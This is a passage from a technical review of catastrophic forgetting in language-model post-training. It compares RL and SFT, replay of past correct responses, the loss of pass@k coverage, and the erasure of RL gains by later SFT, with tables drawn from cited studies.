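| Samples from the current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed samples from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO, which raises correct responses relative to wrong ones, behaved like SFT. The difference therefore came from the source of the samples, not from the use of wrong responses. Chen and colleagues' results for REINFORCE are consistent with this, since it usually learned less than GRPO but forgot little. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE trains only on correct responses, all with equal weight. This is in effect SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new samples at every step, so the SFT loss can preserve old skills when the model generates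 its own training data.

Lai and colleagues propose a different explanation. GRPO makes no update on a prompt when all sampled responses receive the same reward, whereas SFT pushes towards its target on every prompt, including those the model has mastered and those far beyond it. This difference is real, but it doesn't depend on GRPO's advantage formula. On a prompt the model never solves, REINFORCE has no correct response to train on. On a prompt it always solves, each sample produces an update, but the updates cancel on average because the mean of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own samples is zero. Updates on fixed responses from another model don't cancel in this way. When Lai and colleagues removed the prompts that the model never solved before training, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, which gives little support to the idea that updates on such prompts damage old skills.

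*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared SFT data with the model's own samples and found that the SFT data contained many tokens that the model gave a low probability while confidently predicting a different one. A model rarely samples such tokens itself. Excluding them from the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. This is consistent with the SFT loss, in which a few unlikely tokens can account for most of the update.

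### How fresh the samples must be

Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested forms of SFT that need less. In Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt and was then trained on the correct ones for two epochs. This still caused severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned MMLU this way, compared with 28.9 points when it learned from the 70-billion-parameter teacher. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less, even after ten epochs.

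In Iterative-SFT, the model generated new responses at the start of every epoch. Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters roughly matched or exceeded the target accuracy they reached with SFT on the teacher's data, with little or no forgetting. SFT on the responses that GRPO had generated throughout its run gave slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

The failure of Self-SFT is surprising given the theory, because the starting model's correct responses are samples from exactly the distribution that the proof identifies as nearest. A likely explanation is that a handful of fixed samples represent the distribution poorly. After the first updates change the model, the loss keeps raising the probability of the same few responses. Fresh samples would reflect the change, and their updates would largely cancel on prompts the model had learned. Chen and colleagues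 did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the benefit of refreshing the data each epoch.

The trajectories from an RL run differ from the Self-SFT data in two ways that could help. They come from many successive versions of the policy, and they include solutions to problems the starting model could not solve. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

### An old skill and a new one in numbers

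RL forgets less than SFT, even though SFT's forward KL favours broad coverage and might be expected to preserve more than RL's reverse KL. Chen and colleagues modelled this with bell curves, one for the old skill and one for the new. When the policy was a single curve, forward KL did cause slightly less forgetting, reducing the overlap with the old skill by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for reverse KL. When the policy began with two curves, reverse KL moved the second towards the new skill and left the first almost intact, while forward KL, trained on new data, reduced the old overlap by 0.12. The second case is probably closer to practice, because a language model already has many behaviours. Even in that case, reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the new skill lay farther away.

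Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive exact results for two such behaviours. In the simplest case the model can already produce both perfectly, they do not overlap, and training adjusts only the share β of responses that show the old one. Suppose β starts at 90 percent and the desired share is 70 percent. The losses are:

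| Share of old behaviour (β) | Forward KL, new data only | Reverse KL, target 70% old | Forward KL, data 70% old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.20 | infinite |

On new data alone, the forward KL is −log(1 − β), where β is the share of old behaviour, so it is lowest when the old behaviour has disappeared. If training adjusts the log-odds of β with a step size of 1, the first three updates reduce β from 90 percent to 79, 63 and then 47 percent. Training on the reverse KL stops at 70 percent, where the reverse KL is lowest.

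Forward KL also settles at 70 percent if 70 percent of its data shows the old behaviour (last column). The first two losses differ in what their targets contain as well as in direction, and the target for reverse KL includes the old behaviour by assumption. That assumption is reasonable for KL-penalised RL to the extent that the target is a reweighted version of the starting policy. If the target contained only the new behaviour, reverse KL would eliminate the old one too.

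When the behaviours overlap, learning the new one can also distort the old one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that, under reverse KL, the bound on this effect contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the behaviours in standard deviations. The factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2, 0.14 at 4 and 0.01 at 6, so similar behaviours are the least protected. Sampling can also miss the old behaviour. If it makes up 1 percent of responses, a batch of 64 contains no example of it 53 percent of the time, and the update is then based only on the new behaviour.

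### From the new task to other prompts

In these examples, the old and new behaviours compete as responses to the same prompt, but most measured forgetting occurs on other prompts. A model trained on mathematics may get worse at coding, although neither its RL samples nor its SFT data contain any coding. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task causes more forgetting on other tasks.

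Cheng and colleagues offer a possible reason why a small shift on the new task would mean a small shift elsewhere. In their simplified model, a policy first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. If RL multiplies the relative odds of a strategy by some factor on one training prompt, it multiplies them on another prompt by that factor raised to the power c, where c measures how similar the model's internal features are for the two prompts. At c = 0.5, a fourfold change on the training prompt becomes a twofold change on the other, and a hundredfold change becomes tenfold. The derivation assumes that features are fixed and that training prompts do not affect one another, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not prove that large models work this way.

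The theory also predicts that RL with a tiny KL penalty strengthens every strategy that works on a training prompt, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher demonstrates. How much a model forgets during SFT should therefore depend on how closely the teacher matches it. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on correct mathematics responses from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT, from a different family, got worse across tasks outside mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base, from the teacher's family, also got worse on many of these tasks but improved on some knowledge and planning tasks.

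RL can suppress a strategy that another task needs, and the RL-trained models in these experiments also lost some skills. Shen and colleagues found forgetting even on the prompts used for RL.

### Where KL is a poor guide

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. KL values do not compare well across tasks. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 with no loss of other skills, while SFT on IFEval produced a divergence of 61.1 and a 26.2-point drop in other skills. Even within one task, MMLU, Self-SFT produced a lower divergence in the same model than SFT on the teacher's responses (39.3 compared with 48.4) but caused more forgetting.

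*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two models drifted almost equally far by another measure of distance between their outputs. The model trained by SFT kept 83 percent of its earlier performance, while the one trained by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model's own samples, kept 95 percent. Forgetting seems to depend on where the training text comes from as well as on how far the model drifts.

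Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. They looked for a circuit, meaning a set of attention heads (components that pass information between token positions) sufficient to produce the model's behaviour on chemistry questions. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, of which about 52 percent were also in the circuit after SFT and about 68 percent were in the circuit after RL. The RL model also retained more of its earlier skills, even though its outputs had diverged more from the original model's.

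This does not directly contradict the result of Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured KL on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the tests of old skills. The circuit came from chemistry questions, so its preservation is only indirect evidence about old skills such as coding. The RL run also continued from the SFT checkpoint, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. If the result holds beyond one model, it suggests that an RL phase can restore some of the internal structure that an earlier SFT phase disrupted.

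### What to expect from SFT on RL trajectories

On this evidence, SFT on RL trajectories should cause much less forgetting than SFT on outside demonstrations, and about as much as RL itself or slightly more. It matched RL in the digit experiment and caused slightly more forgetting in the SFT runs on GRPO data. However, this prediction depends on the training conditions.

If SFT starts from the RL checkpoint and uses its latest samples, the data are on-policy at first. The main risk is overfitting to individual responses over several epochs on a fixed set, as probably happened with Self-SFT. Fresh samples, fewer epochs or a lower learning rate should reduce this risk. If SFT starts from the model before RL, the same samples are off-policy to the extent that RL changed the policy. Training on them should disrupt the model little after a short RL run and more after a long one. Rewriting the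 samples with another model would add wording that neither checkpoint would produce, which should increase forgetting.

RL trajectories from one domain also do nothing to reinforce skills in other domains. Accidental damage is limited because the trajectories are close to the starting policy, but the SFT loss will not correct any damage that occurs. A developer can monitor this risk by measuring KL from the pre-RL model on the RL prompts during SFT. If it rises well above the RL policy's own KL from that model, SFT has stopped reproducing the RL policy and is probably fitting particular responses, and the model is then more likely to lose old skills.

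## What a single RL phase loses on its own

RL does less damage than SFT to skills outside its training tasks, but during RL the model can lose ability on the training tasks themselves, before any SFT. Shen and colleagues call this *endogenous forgetting*, because its cause lies inside the training process. Ordinary catastrophic forgetting follows a switch to new data, whereas here the dataset stays fixed and the algorithm keeps drawing prompts from it at random. The model still learns from changing material because the policy generates the responses it trains on.

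### How the policy changes its own training data

The policy determines which prompts produce a gradient, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong responses. If the model solves a prompt with probability m, a group of eight is mixed with probability 1 − m⁸ − (1 − m)⁸. That is 99 percent when m is 0.5, 57 percent when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8 percent when it is 0.01 or 0.99. A prompt therefore starts to contribute to training as the model begins to solve it and mostly stops once the model has mastered it.

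The policy also determines which responses an update reinforces. Late in training, the model may solve a prompt differently than it did early on. Updates then strengthen the new method, and nothing maintains the old one.

All prompts share the same weights, so updates from other prompts can lower the success rate on a mastered prompt. If the rate falls a little, the prompt's groups again contain both correct and incorrect responses, and RL can raise the rate again, so the prompt may alternate between learned and unlearned. If the rate falls so low that the model no longer samples a correct response, GRPO has nothing to reinforce and the loss may be permanent.

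In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied mastered prompts, meaning those for which every sampled response was correct. When training returned to these prompts, 269 of 1,275 groups of responses (21 percent) contained a wrong answer. Not all of these are real losses, because a prompt that the model solves 97 percent of the time will produce at least one wrong answer in a group of eight 22 percent of the time, even if the policy has not changed. In a more convincing experiment, Qin and colleagues started from one checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of immediate review.

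### Attained gain and unrecovered loss

Shen and colleagues' two measures separate these losses from the gains. If m(q, t) is the pass@1 on prompt q at checkpoint t, and m*(q, t) is its best value so far, the measures are averages over the evaluation prompts of:

- attained gain: m*(q, t) − m(q, 0)
- unrecovered loss: m*(q, t) − m(q, t)

Subtracting the unrecovered loss from the attained gain cancels m* and leaves the net gain, m(q, t) − m(q, 0). If a prompt goes from 20 percent to 70 percent and then falls to 40 percent, its attained gain is 50 points, its unrecovered loss is 30 points and its net gain is 20 points.

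Qwen3-8B-Base had a pass@1 of 23.7 percent before RL training on competition mathematics. Standard RL produced an attained gain of 28.2 points, but the unrecovered loss was 17.5 points, or 62 percent of that gain. The net gain was therefore 10.7 points, for a final score of 34.4 percent. When Shen and colleagues added replay of past successes, the attained gain fell to 22.1 points, but the unrecovered loss fell by more, to 4.5, so the net gain rose to 17.6 points and the final score to 41.3 percent.

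Sampling noise can exaggerate both quantities. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a model whose ability never changed would still appear to have forgotten something. As a check, Shen and colleagues split each prompt's responses in half, using one half to pick the best checkpoint and the other to measure it. This method tends to underestimate forgetting. On training prompts, it still showed growing losses in mathematics but only small ones in coding.

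Noise is a larger problem for simpler counts. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* counted the questions that a model answered correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the end of training. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, this share was 15.8 percent on MATH-500 and 40.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA figure is weak evidence of forgetting because each question has four answer options. A model that guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90 percent of the questions and right at the end on 25 percent. The MATH-500 figure is more informative because the answers are hard to guess.

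### The same trajectories in two orders

Shen and colleagues tested whether the changing data alone can cause forgetting, without RL updates. They first ran GRPO in six combinations of model and task and saved every response with a positive advantage. They then fine-tuned two copies of the original model on the saved responses, one in the order RL had produced them and the other in shuffled order. Both runs made a single pass through the data with identical settings, so only the order differed.

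The tasks were mathematics, programming, and Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. Each cell gives the result for time order first, then for shuffled order, in percent or percentage points.

| Task and model | Unrecovered loss | Pass@64 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 7.2 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 |
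| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 / 3.6 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 23.2 / 26.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.3 / 4.4 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 21.5 / 22.2 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 / 2.9 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 66.1 / 64.8 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.4 / 4.3 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 53.2 / 57.0 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 7.3 / 2.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 61.7 / 62.8 |

Time order caused more unrecovered loss in all six settings and lower pass@64 in five. It also produced higher attained gains in all six, by 1.6 to 5.4 points. In two settings, Knights and Knaves and coding with Qwen2.5-3B, the higher gains outweighed the extra forgetting, so time order finished with higher pass@1. Training on the data in the order RL produced it thus seems to help learning but harm retention. One possible reason is that the last responses come from the strongest policy and influence the model most because it sees them last.

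Shen and colleagues also tracked Llama's loss on coding responses the time-ordered run had already used. Both runs fitted the current batch about equally well. On the earlier responses, the shuffled run's loss stayed lower, while the time-ordered run's loss levelled off and then rose slowly.

The saved data left out prompts on which every response was correct, since those responses have zero advantage, so the forgetting might have come from losing mastered prompts. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with these responses included and found nearly the same losses, which shows that keeping mastered prompts in the data is not enough to prevent forgetting if the data still arrive in time order. Time order now gave lower pass@64 in all six settings and still gave higher pass@1 in the same two as before.

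### Replaying past successes

Shuffling requires the whole run's data in advance, which is possible in a later SFT phase but not during RL. Replay can be used during RL instead. Shen and colleagues store each correct response, and at every step they add 0.1 times the average per-token log-probability of some stored responses to the GRPO objective. This term is a small SFT loss on the model's own earlier correct responses, and it raises their probability even if the current policy would no longer sample them.

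Prompts the model solves easily would dominate a random draw from the store, so the method weights each prompt by one minus its most recently observed success rate. A prompt last solved once in eight tries gets a weight of 0.875, seven times that of a prompt solved seven times in eight. After a prompt is replayed, its weight drops to zero and recovers over one epoch, which prevents the same few prompts from being replayed repeatedly. Replay does not help with prompts the model has never solved, because they have no stored response.

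The next table compares the starting model, standard RL and RL with replay, in that order.

| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Unrecovered loss (RL / replay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 / 93.4 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 / 31.8 / 58.6 | 22.4 / 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 / 23.1 / 25.5 | 63.6 / 54.0 / 62.7 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
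| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.3 / 19.7 / 19.9 | 60.2 / 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.7 / 34.4 / 41.3 | 77.3 / 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.2 / 63.0 / 65.2 | 84.8 / 70.3 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.4 / 66.7 / 67.0 | 85.8 / 80.0 / 83.5 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.8 / 60.5 / 59.6 | 80.8 / 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

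Replay improved pass@64 over standard RL in every setting and pass@1 in all but one. In mathematics and coding, it restored most of the lost coverage, but pass@64 never quite returned to the starting model's level. Both methods ran for the same number of gradient steps, but the replay runs also trained on stored responses at each step, so their compute was not equal.

The largest difference was on Cryptarithm, a set of addition puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Standard RL largely stopped improving within 150 steps and ended at 31.8 percent, while replay reached 58.6. Under standard RL, the share of training prompts with mixed groups quickly fell to zero, which left no gradient. Its final pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8 percent, which means the model solved each test puzzle either every time or never.

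Unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points despite this failure. It averages lost probability over all prompts, so it would be one point even if the success rate on every test puzzle fell from 1 percent to zero. RL could not continue without such rare successes. A low unrecovered loss is therefore reassuring only if pass@k at a large k has not fallen either.

Qin and colleagues' method, ReMind, addresses forgetting without storing responses. It puts previously mastered prompts back into the batch and samples new responses from the current policy. These reviews made up about 2 percent of the training prompts and raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.3 percent with GRPO to 64.1. The best method Qin and colleagues tested that replays stored responses reached 62.0, but they did not test Shen and colleagues' method. New samples show how far a skill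 has slipped, but unlike stored responses, they cannot restore a solution the model has stopped producing.

### Why a KL penalty protects less

Shen and colleagues tested KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01, which keep the policy near the model that RL started from. In mathematics, both penalties reduced the gain and left more unrecovered loss than replay did. In coding, where the starting model already had a pass@64 above 80 percent, the stronger penalty preserved most of that coverage but sharply limited learning.

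A penalty that pulls the model towards its starting point cannot protect skills that RL adds later, because the starting model does not have them. Developers can reset the reference to a later checkpoint, but the penalty would still restrain changes to wrong responses as much as changes to correct ones. Replay, by contrast, acts only on responses that have passed the checker.

At the higher learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, standard RL collapsed in mathematics, and the KL penalty did not reliably prevent this. Training with replay stayed stable at both rates.

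Another alternative is to store past rewards instead of past responses. If the model used to solve a prompt and now fails on every try, the average stored reward is above zero, so the failures get negative advantages instead of zero. This discourages the current wrong answers but doesn't show the model the right one. On coding, it improved pass@1 over standard RL but left more unrecovered loss than replay.

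All of these experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues expect the mechanism to operate in larger models too, because it follows from how on-policy RL generates its data, but larger networks may have less interference between prompts. Their evaluations capped responses at about 3,000 tokens, so some apparent forgetting could come from solutions that became too long to finish within the cap.

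### Higher pass@1, lower pass@k

The loss of coverage in mathematics and coding matches an earlier, more disputed result. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after RL. The RL models solved more problems with one try at each, but the starting models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell. The starting models could solve nearly all the problems that the RL models could solve.

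Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain its higher coverage. The RL model's lower entropy explains only part of the gap. When the researchers raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained lower.

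A similar pattern appears when models use tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pre-trained models with their post-trained versions. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, post-training of Gemma-4-31B raised the share of tasks solved in all 128 tries from 0 to 26 percent, but it also raised the share never solved from 12 to 44 percent. In the Gemma family, the pre-trained model needed more than 128 tries to overtake the post-trained one at 4 billion parameters but only about 3 at 31 billion, which suggests that scale does not remove the problem. However, post-training in these models includes more than RL, and only the pre-trained models received a special prompt and more forgiving tool parsing.

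RL does not always reduce coverage. Shen and colleagues found that pass@64 rose on Knights and Knaves and on Cryptarithm, where the starting model had a pass@1 below 7 percent. Cheng and colleagues found that RL lowered pass@1024 on most mathematics benchmarks but raised it from 34 to 51 percent on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model almost never solved. RL seems to widen coverage mainly on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports an exception. Its 27-billion-parameter model, which writes formal program specifications, solved 85.7 percent of problems within 256 tries before RL and 96.3 percent after. It gained 33 problems that it could not solve before RL and lost only one.

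Even where coverage falls, the model may have learned to solve some new problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) measured both gains and losses for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 256 tries per problem. On average over five benchmarks, GRPO lost 6.3 percent of the problems and gained 5.4 percent. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A problem with a true success rate of one in eight has a pass@256 of practically 100 percent, so more practice on it cannot raise that figure, but it can narrow the policy and push out rare solutions to other problems.

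They tested this by training only on problems that the model had solved a chosen number of times in eight tries. Training on problems it had never solved raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on two difficult benchmarks. This was possible because their version of RL, unlike GRPO, penalises wrong responses even when the whole group is wrong. Training on problems with more successes led to larger declines in pass@256. In ordinary RL, average pass@256 on these benchmarks fell from 79.7 percent before training to 75.2 at epoch 5 and 70.6 at epoch 20. Pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between epochs 5 and 20, so stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided about half of the decline in pass@256 with almost no loss of accuracy.

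Other replies concern what the gains consist of. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or answering more reliably. Problems the starting model failed in all eight tries contributed at most 2.1 points. A change in prompt format can also look like wider coverage. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes large gains after RL when the prompt suppressed the model's thinking mode. With thinking enabled before and after RL, the differences at 192 tries were 10 and 2 points for two RL models, and neither was statistically significant.

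RL can widen coverage more reliably when the model is also trained on solutions it could not find itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated SFT and RL for three rounds. In each round they chose ten problems that the model solved only after many tries and ten that it failed to solve in 256 tries, fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions, and then ran GRPO. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions are off-policy data, though, and the study tested only mathematics, so any harm to other skills is unknown.

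## How SFT on outside demonstrations overwrites skills gained by RL

Solutions from a stronger model can teach a model to solve problems it never solves under RL, but training on them after RL can also undo what the model learned from RL. In one comparison, a mathematics model lost more than three quarters of its RL gain this way. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which call for different remedies: a conflict between the two objectives, the size of the SFT updates, and a minority of target tokens that differ from the tokens the model predicts with high confidence.

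### The two steps in both orders

In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both SFT before RL and RL before SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. The SFT stage used 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the RL stage used GRPO on the same problems for 500 steps.

| Test | No training | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL | RL, then SFT | RL, then SFT with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
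| AIME 2024 | 14.1 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| AMC | 44.8 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 40.4 | 45.2 |
| MATH-500 | 64.8 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| Minerva | 16.5 | 37.1 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 32.0 | 26.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.6 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 34.0 | 47.3 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

SFT after RL removed 12.0 of the 15.4 points that RL had added, but the loss varied by benchmark. The model ended below its starting score on the two American competitions, AIME and AMC, while on Minerva it kept 15.5 of the 19.9 points it had gained.

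The model finished 10 points below 47.3 percent, the score of SFT alone. If it had simply exchanged its own methods for R1's, it should have finished near that score. It therefore lost much of what it had learned through RL without acquiring the skill in the demonstrations.

To find the reason, Fu and colleagues examined the model's entropy. After RL, its outputs were close to deterministic. When SFT began, entropy rose quickly and accuracy dropped sharply. Entropy then declined slowly and levelled off after about 90 steps, roughly a quarter of one pass through the data. In a model without prior RL, entropy rose only briefly under SFT and then kept falling as scores improved. They conclude that RL reduces a model's plasticity, its capacity to learn from further training.

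A simpler explanation also fits the entropy curves. A model partway between the style learned in RL and the style of the R1 solutions could be uncertain at many tokens and proficient in neither style. The two styles are very different. In tests of the same base model, *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* reports an average response of 653 tokens after RL and 10,166 after SFT. Fu and colleagues also found that SFT changed token probabilities throughout a response, whereas RL changed only a few and left those for numbers and statements in proofs mostly unchanged.

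The KL penalty in the last column hardly helped, but it pulled the model towards the original base model, which lacks the skills RL added. A penalty towards the RL checkpoint would be a fairer test. The column is also suspect because four of its five scores are identical to those that Fu and colleagues report elsewhere for penalised SFT with no RL, and the fifth differs by 0.1 points.

### SRFT and its baseline

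Fu and colleagues responded by merging the two steps in a method called SRFT, which trains on R1's solutions and the model's own samples at the same time. SRFT multiplies the SFT loss by 0.5 · e^(−H), where H is the policy's current entropy, so demonstrations count for less when the model is uncertain. The weight falls from 0.47 at an entropy of 0.06 to 0.25 at an entropy of 0.69. A second weight, 0.1 · e^H, applies to the model's own correct samples and slows the loss of variety.

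SRFT averaged 59.1 percent on the five tests. Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered this to 55.1, and fixing the other weight at 1 lowered it to 56.2. These ablations don't isolate the role of entropy, because the entropy formula never sets the SFT weight above 0.5. A fixed weight of 1 therefore at least doubles the influence of the demonstrations, and a smaller constant might have worked as well as the formula.

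The advantage over ordinary SFT followed by RL has not held up. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that several studies had compared their methods with weak SFT baselines. The main cause was a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, that discarded all but the first part of each accumulated gradient. SRFT's baseline instead used a learning rate ten times lower than in comparable work. With sound settings, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 percent on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for SRFT. SRFT still led on three tests outside mathematics, with 62.5 percent against 59.9.

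Limozin and colleagues did not rerun RL followed by SFT at the higher learning rate. SFT alone scored 5.5 points more on their tests at that rate, so the higher rate might also have taught the RL-trained model more of R1's method and offset some of the loss. It might equally have erased the RL skills faster.

### Two theorems on whether the loss is inevitable

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that the second step always damages the gains from the first, whether SFT or RL comes first. They give a theorem for each order.

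For SFT followed by RL, they assume that SFT has matched its data exactly, so that the SFT policy π_S is the distribution the data came from. RL then maximises reward with a KL penalty of weight β towards π_S. Its best policy is the reweighted form of π_S introduced earlier:

π_R(y | x) = π_S(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the SFT policy's responses to the prompt. Taking logarithms shows that the SFT loss on a response changes by log Z − r/β. Averaged over the SFT data, the change is

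log Z − (average reward)/β

This is the average of log(π_S/π_R) over responses from π_S, which is KL(π_S ‖ π_R). A KL divergence is never negative, so the loss cannot fall. It stays the same only if every response the SFT policy gives to a prompt earns the same reward.

If the SFT policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, rewards are 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, and β = 1, then Z = 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.86 and ln Z = 0.62. The success rate rises from 50 to 73 percent. The SFT loss falls by 0.38 nats (natural-log units) on correct responses and rises by 0.62 on wrong ones, so the average SFT loss rises by 0.12. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the success rate exceeds 99.9 percent and the average loss rises by 4.3 nats.

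A policy that matches its SFT data exactly already has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to the policy raises that loss, even one that removes mistakes. The theorem is correct, but a higher SFT loss here doesn't mean the model has lost a skill. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, RL after SFT raised the average score by 5.2 points.

The second theorem concerns reward when SFT follows RL. Niu and colleagues assume that SFT moves the policy by at least some minimum KL divergence from the RL policy, and they conclude that the reward must fall by at least a fixed positive amount. The proof relies on a condition, which they assert but do not derive, that near the RL policy, every move away lowers reward in proportion to its KL divergence.

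That condition fails whenever a prompt has several correct responses. Suppose the RL policy writes response A 75 percent of the time and response B 25 percent, and both are correct. If SFT swaps these percentages, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.55 nats, but the reward is unchanged.

The condition also fails when RL has not reached the highest possible reward, whether because training stopped early or because of the KL penalty. In the example with β = 1, RL converges at 73 percent success because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward. SFT on correct responses could raise success to 80 percent, which increases the reward while moving the policy by only 0.013 nats. The condition does hold for the penalised objective, which falls by exactly β times the KL divergence from the best policy, but that fall can come entirely from the penalty, with no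 loss of reward.

A simpler result in the same paper limits how much SFT can raise the reward, based on the KL divergence between the SFT and RL policies, which developers can measure. The underlying inequality works in both directions, so it also limits how much SFT can lower the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the success rate can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 nats permits a change of at most 10 percentage points. This limit loosens quickly as responses get longer. An average of 0.001 nats per token over 2,000 tokens adds up to 2 nats, which raises the limit to 100 points.

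Niu and colleagues tested both orders of SFT and RL on the very small model Qwen3-0.6B, using CoLA, a set of 10,657 English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose at once and eventually exceeded the original model's loss. When SFT followed RL, the reward dropped sharply. Accuracy was 69.5 percent before either stage and 67.2 percent after RL followed by two epochs of SFT. The evaluation accepted labels in any format, so formatting alone does not explain the drop below the starting score.

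The 2.3-point drop is weak evidence for a general law. Chance could produce a difference that large on a test of about 1,000 sentences, roughly a tenth of the dataset. The SFT targets were also the correct labels for the task that RL had rewarded, so a model that learned them perfectly would have earned the maximum reward. The drop therefore reflects how this model learned, not a conflict between the objectives.

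### Larger weight changes, and what pruning does to them

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* proposes that SFT erases skills gained by RL because it changes the model's weights more than RL does. Its evidence includes two experiments on how much of each method's weight change the model needs. Both used Qwen2.5-Math models, with the same learning rate and amount of data for SFT and RL, and measured average pass@1 on six benchmarks.

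The first test discarded a random half of the gradient's components at every step. By the end of training, this had lowered RL's score by 4.2 points and SFT's by 0.7. The second test trained each model normally and then undid a random share of the weight changes. With half of the changes undone, RL's score fell from 35.5 to 29.9 percent. SFT's score rose from 29.3 to 29.6 percent with a tenth of its changes undone, and was still 28.4 percent with half undone.

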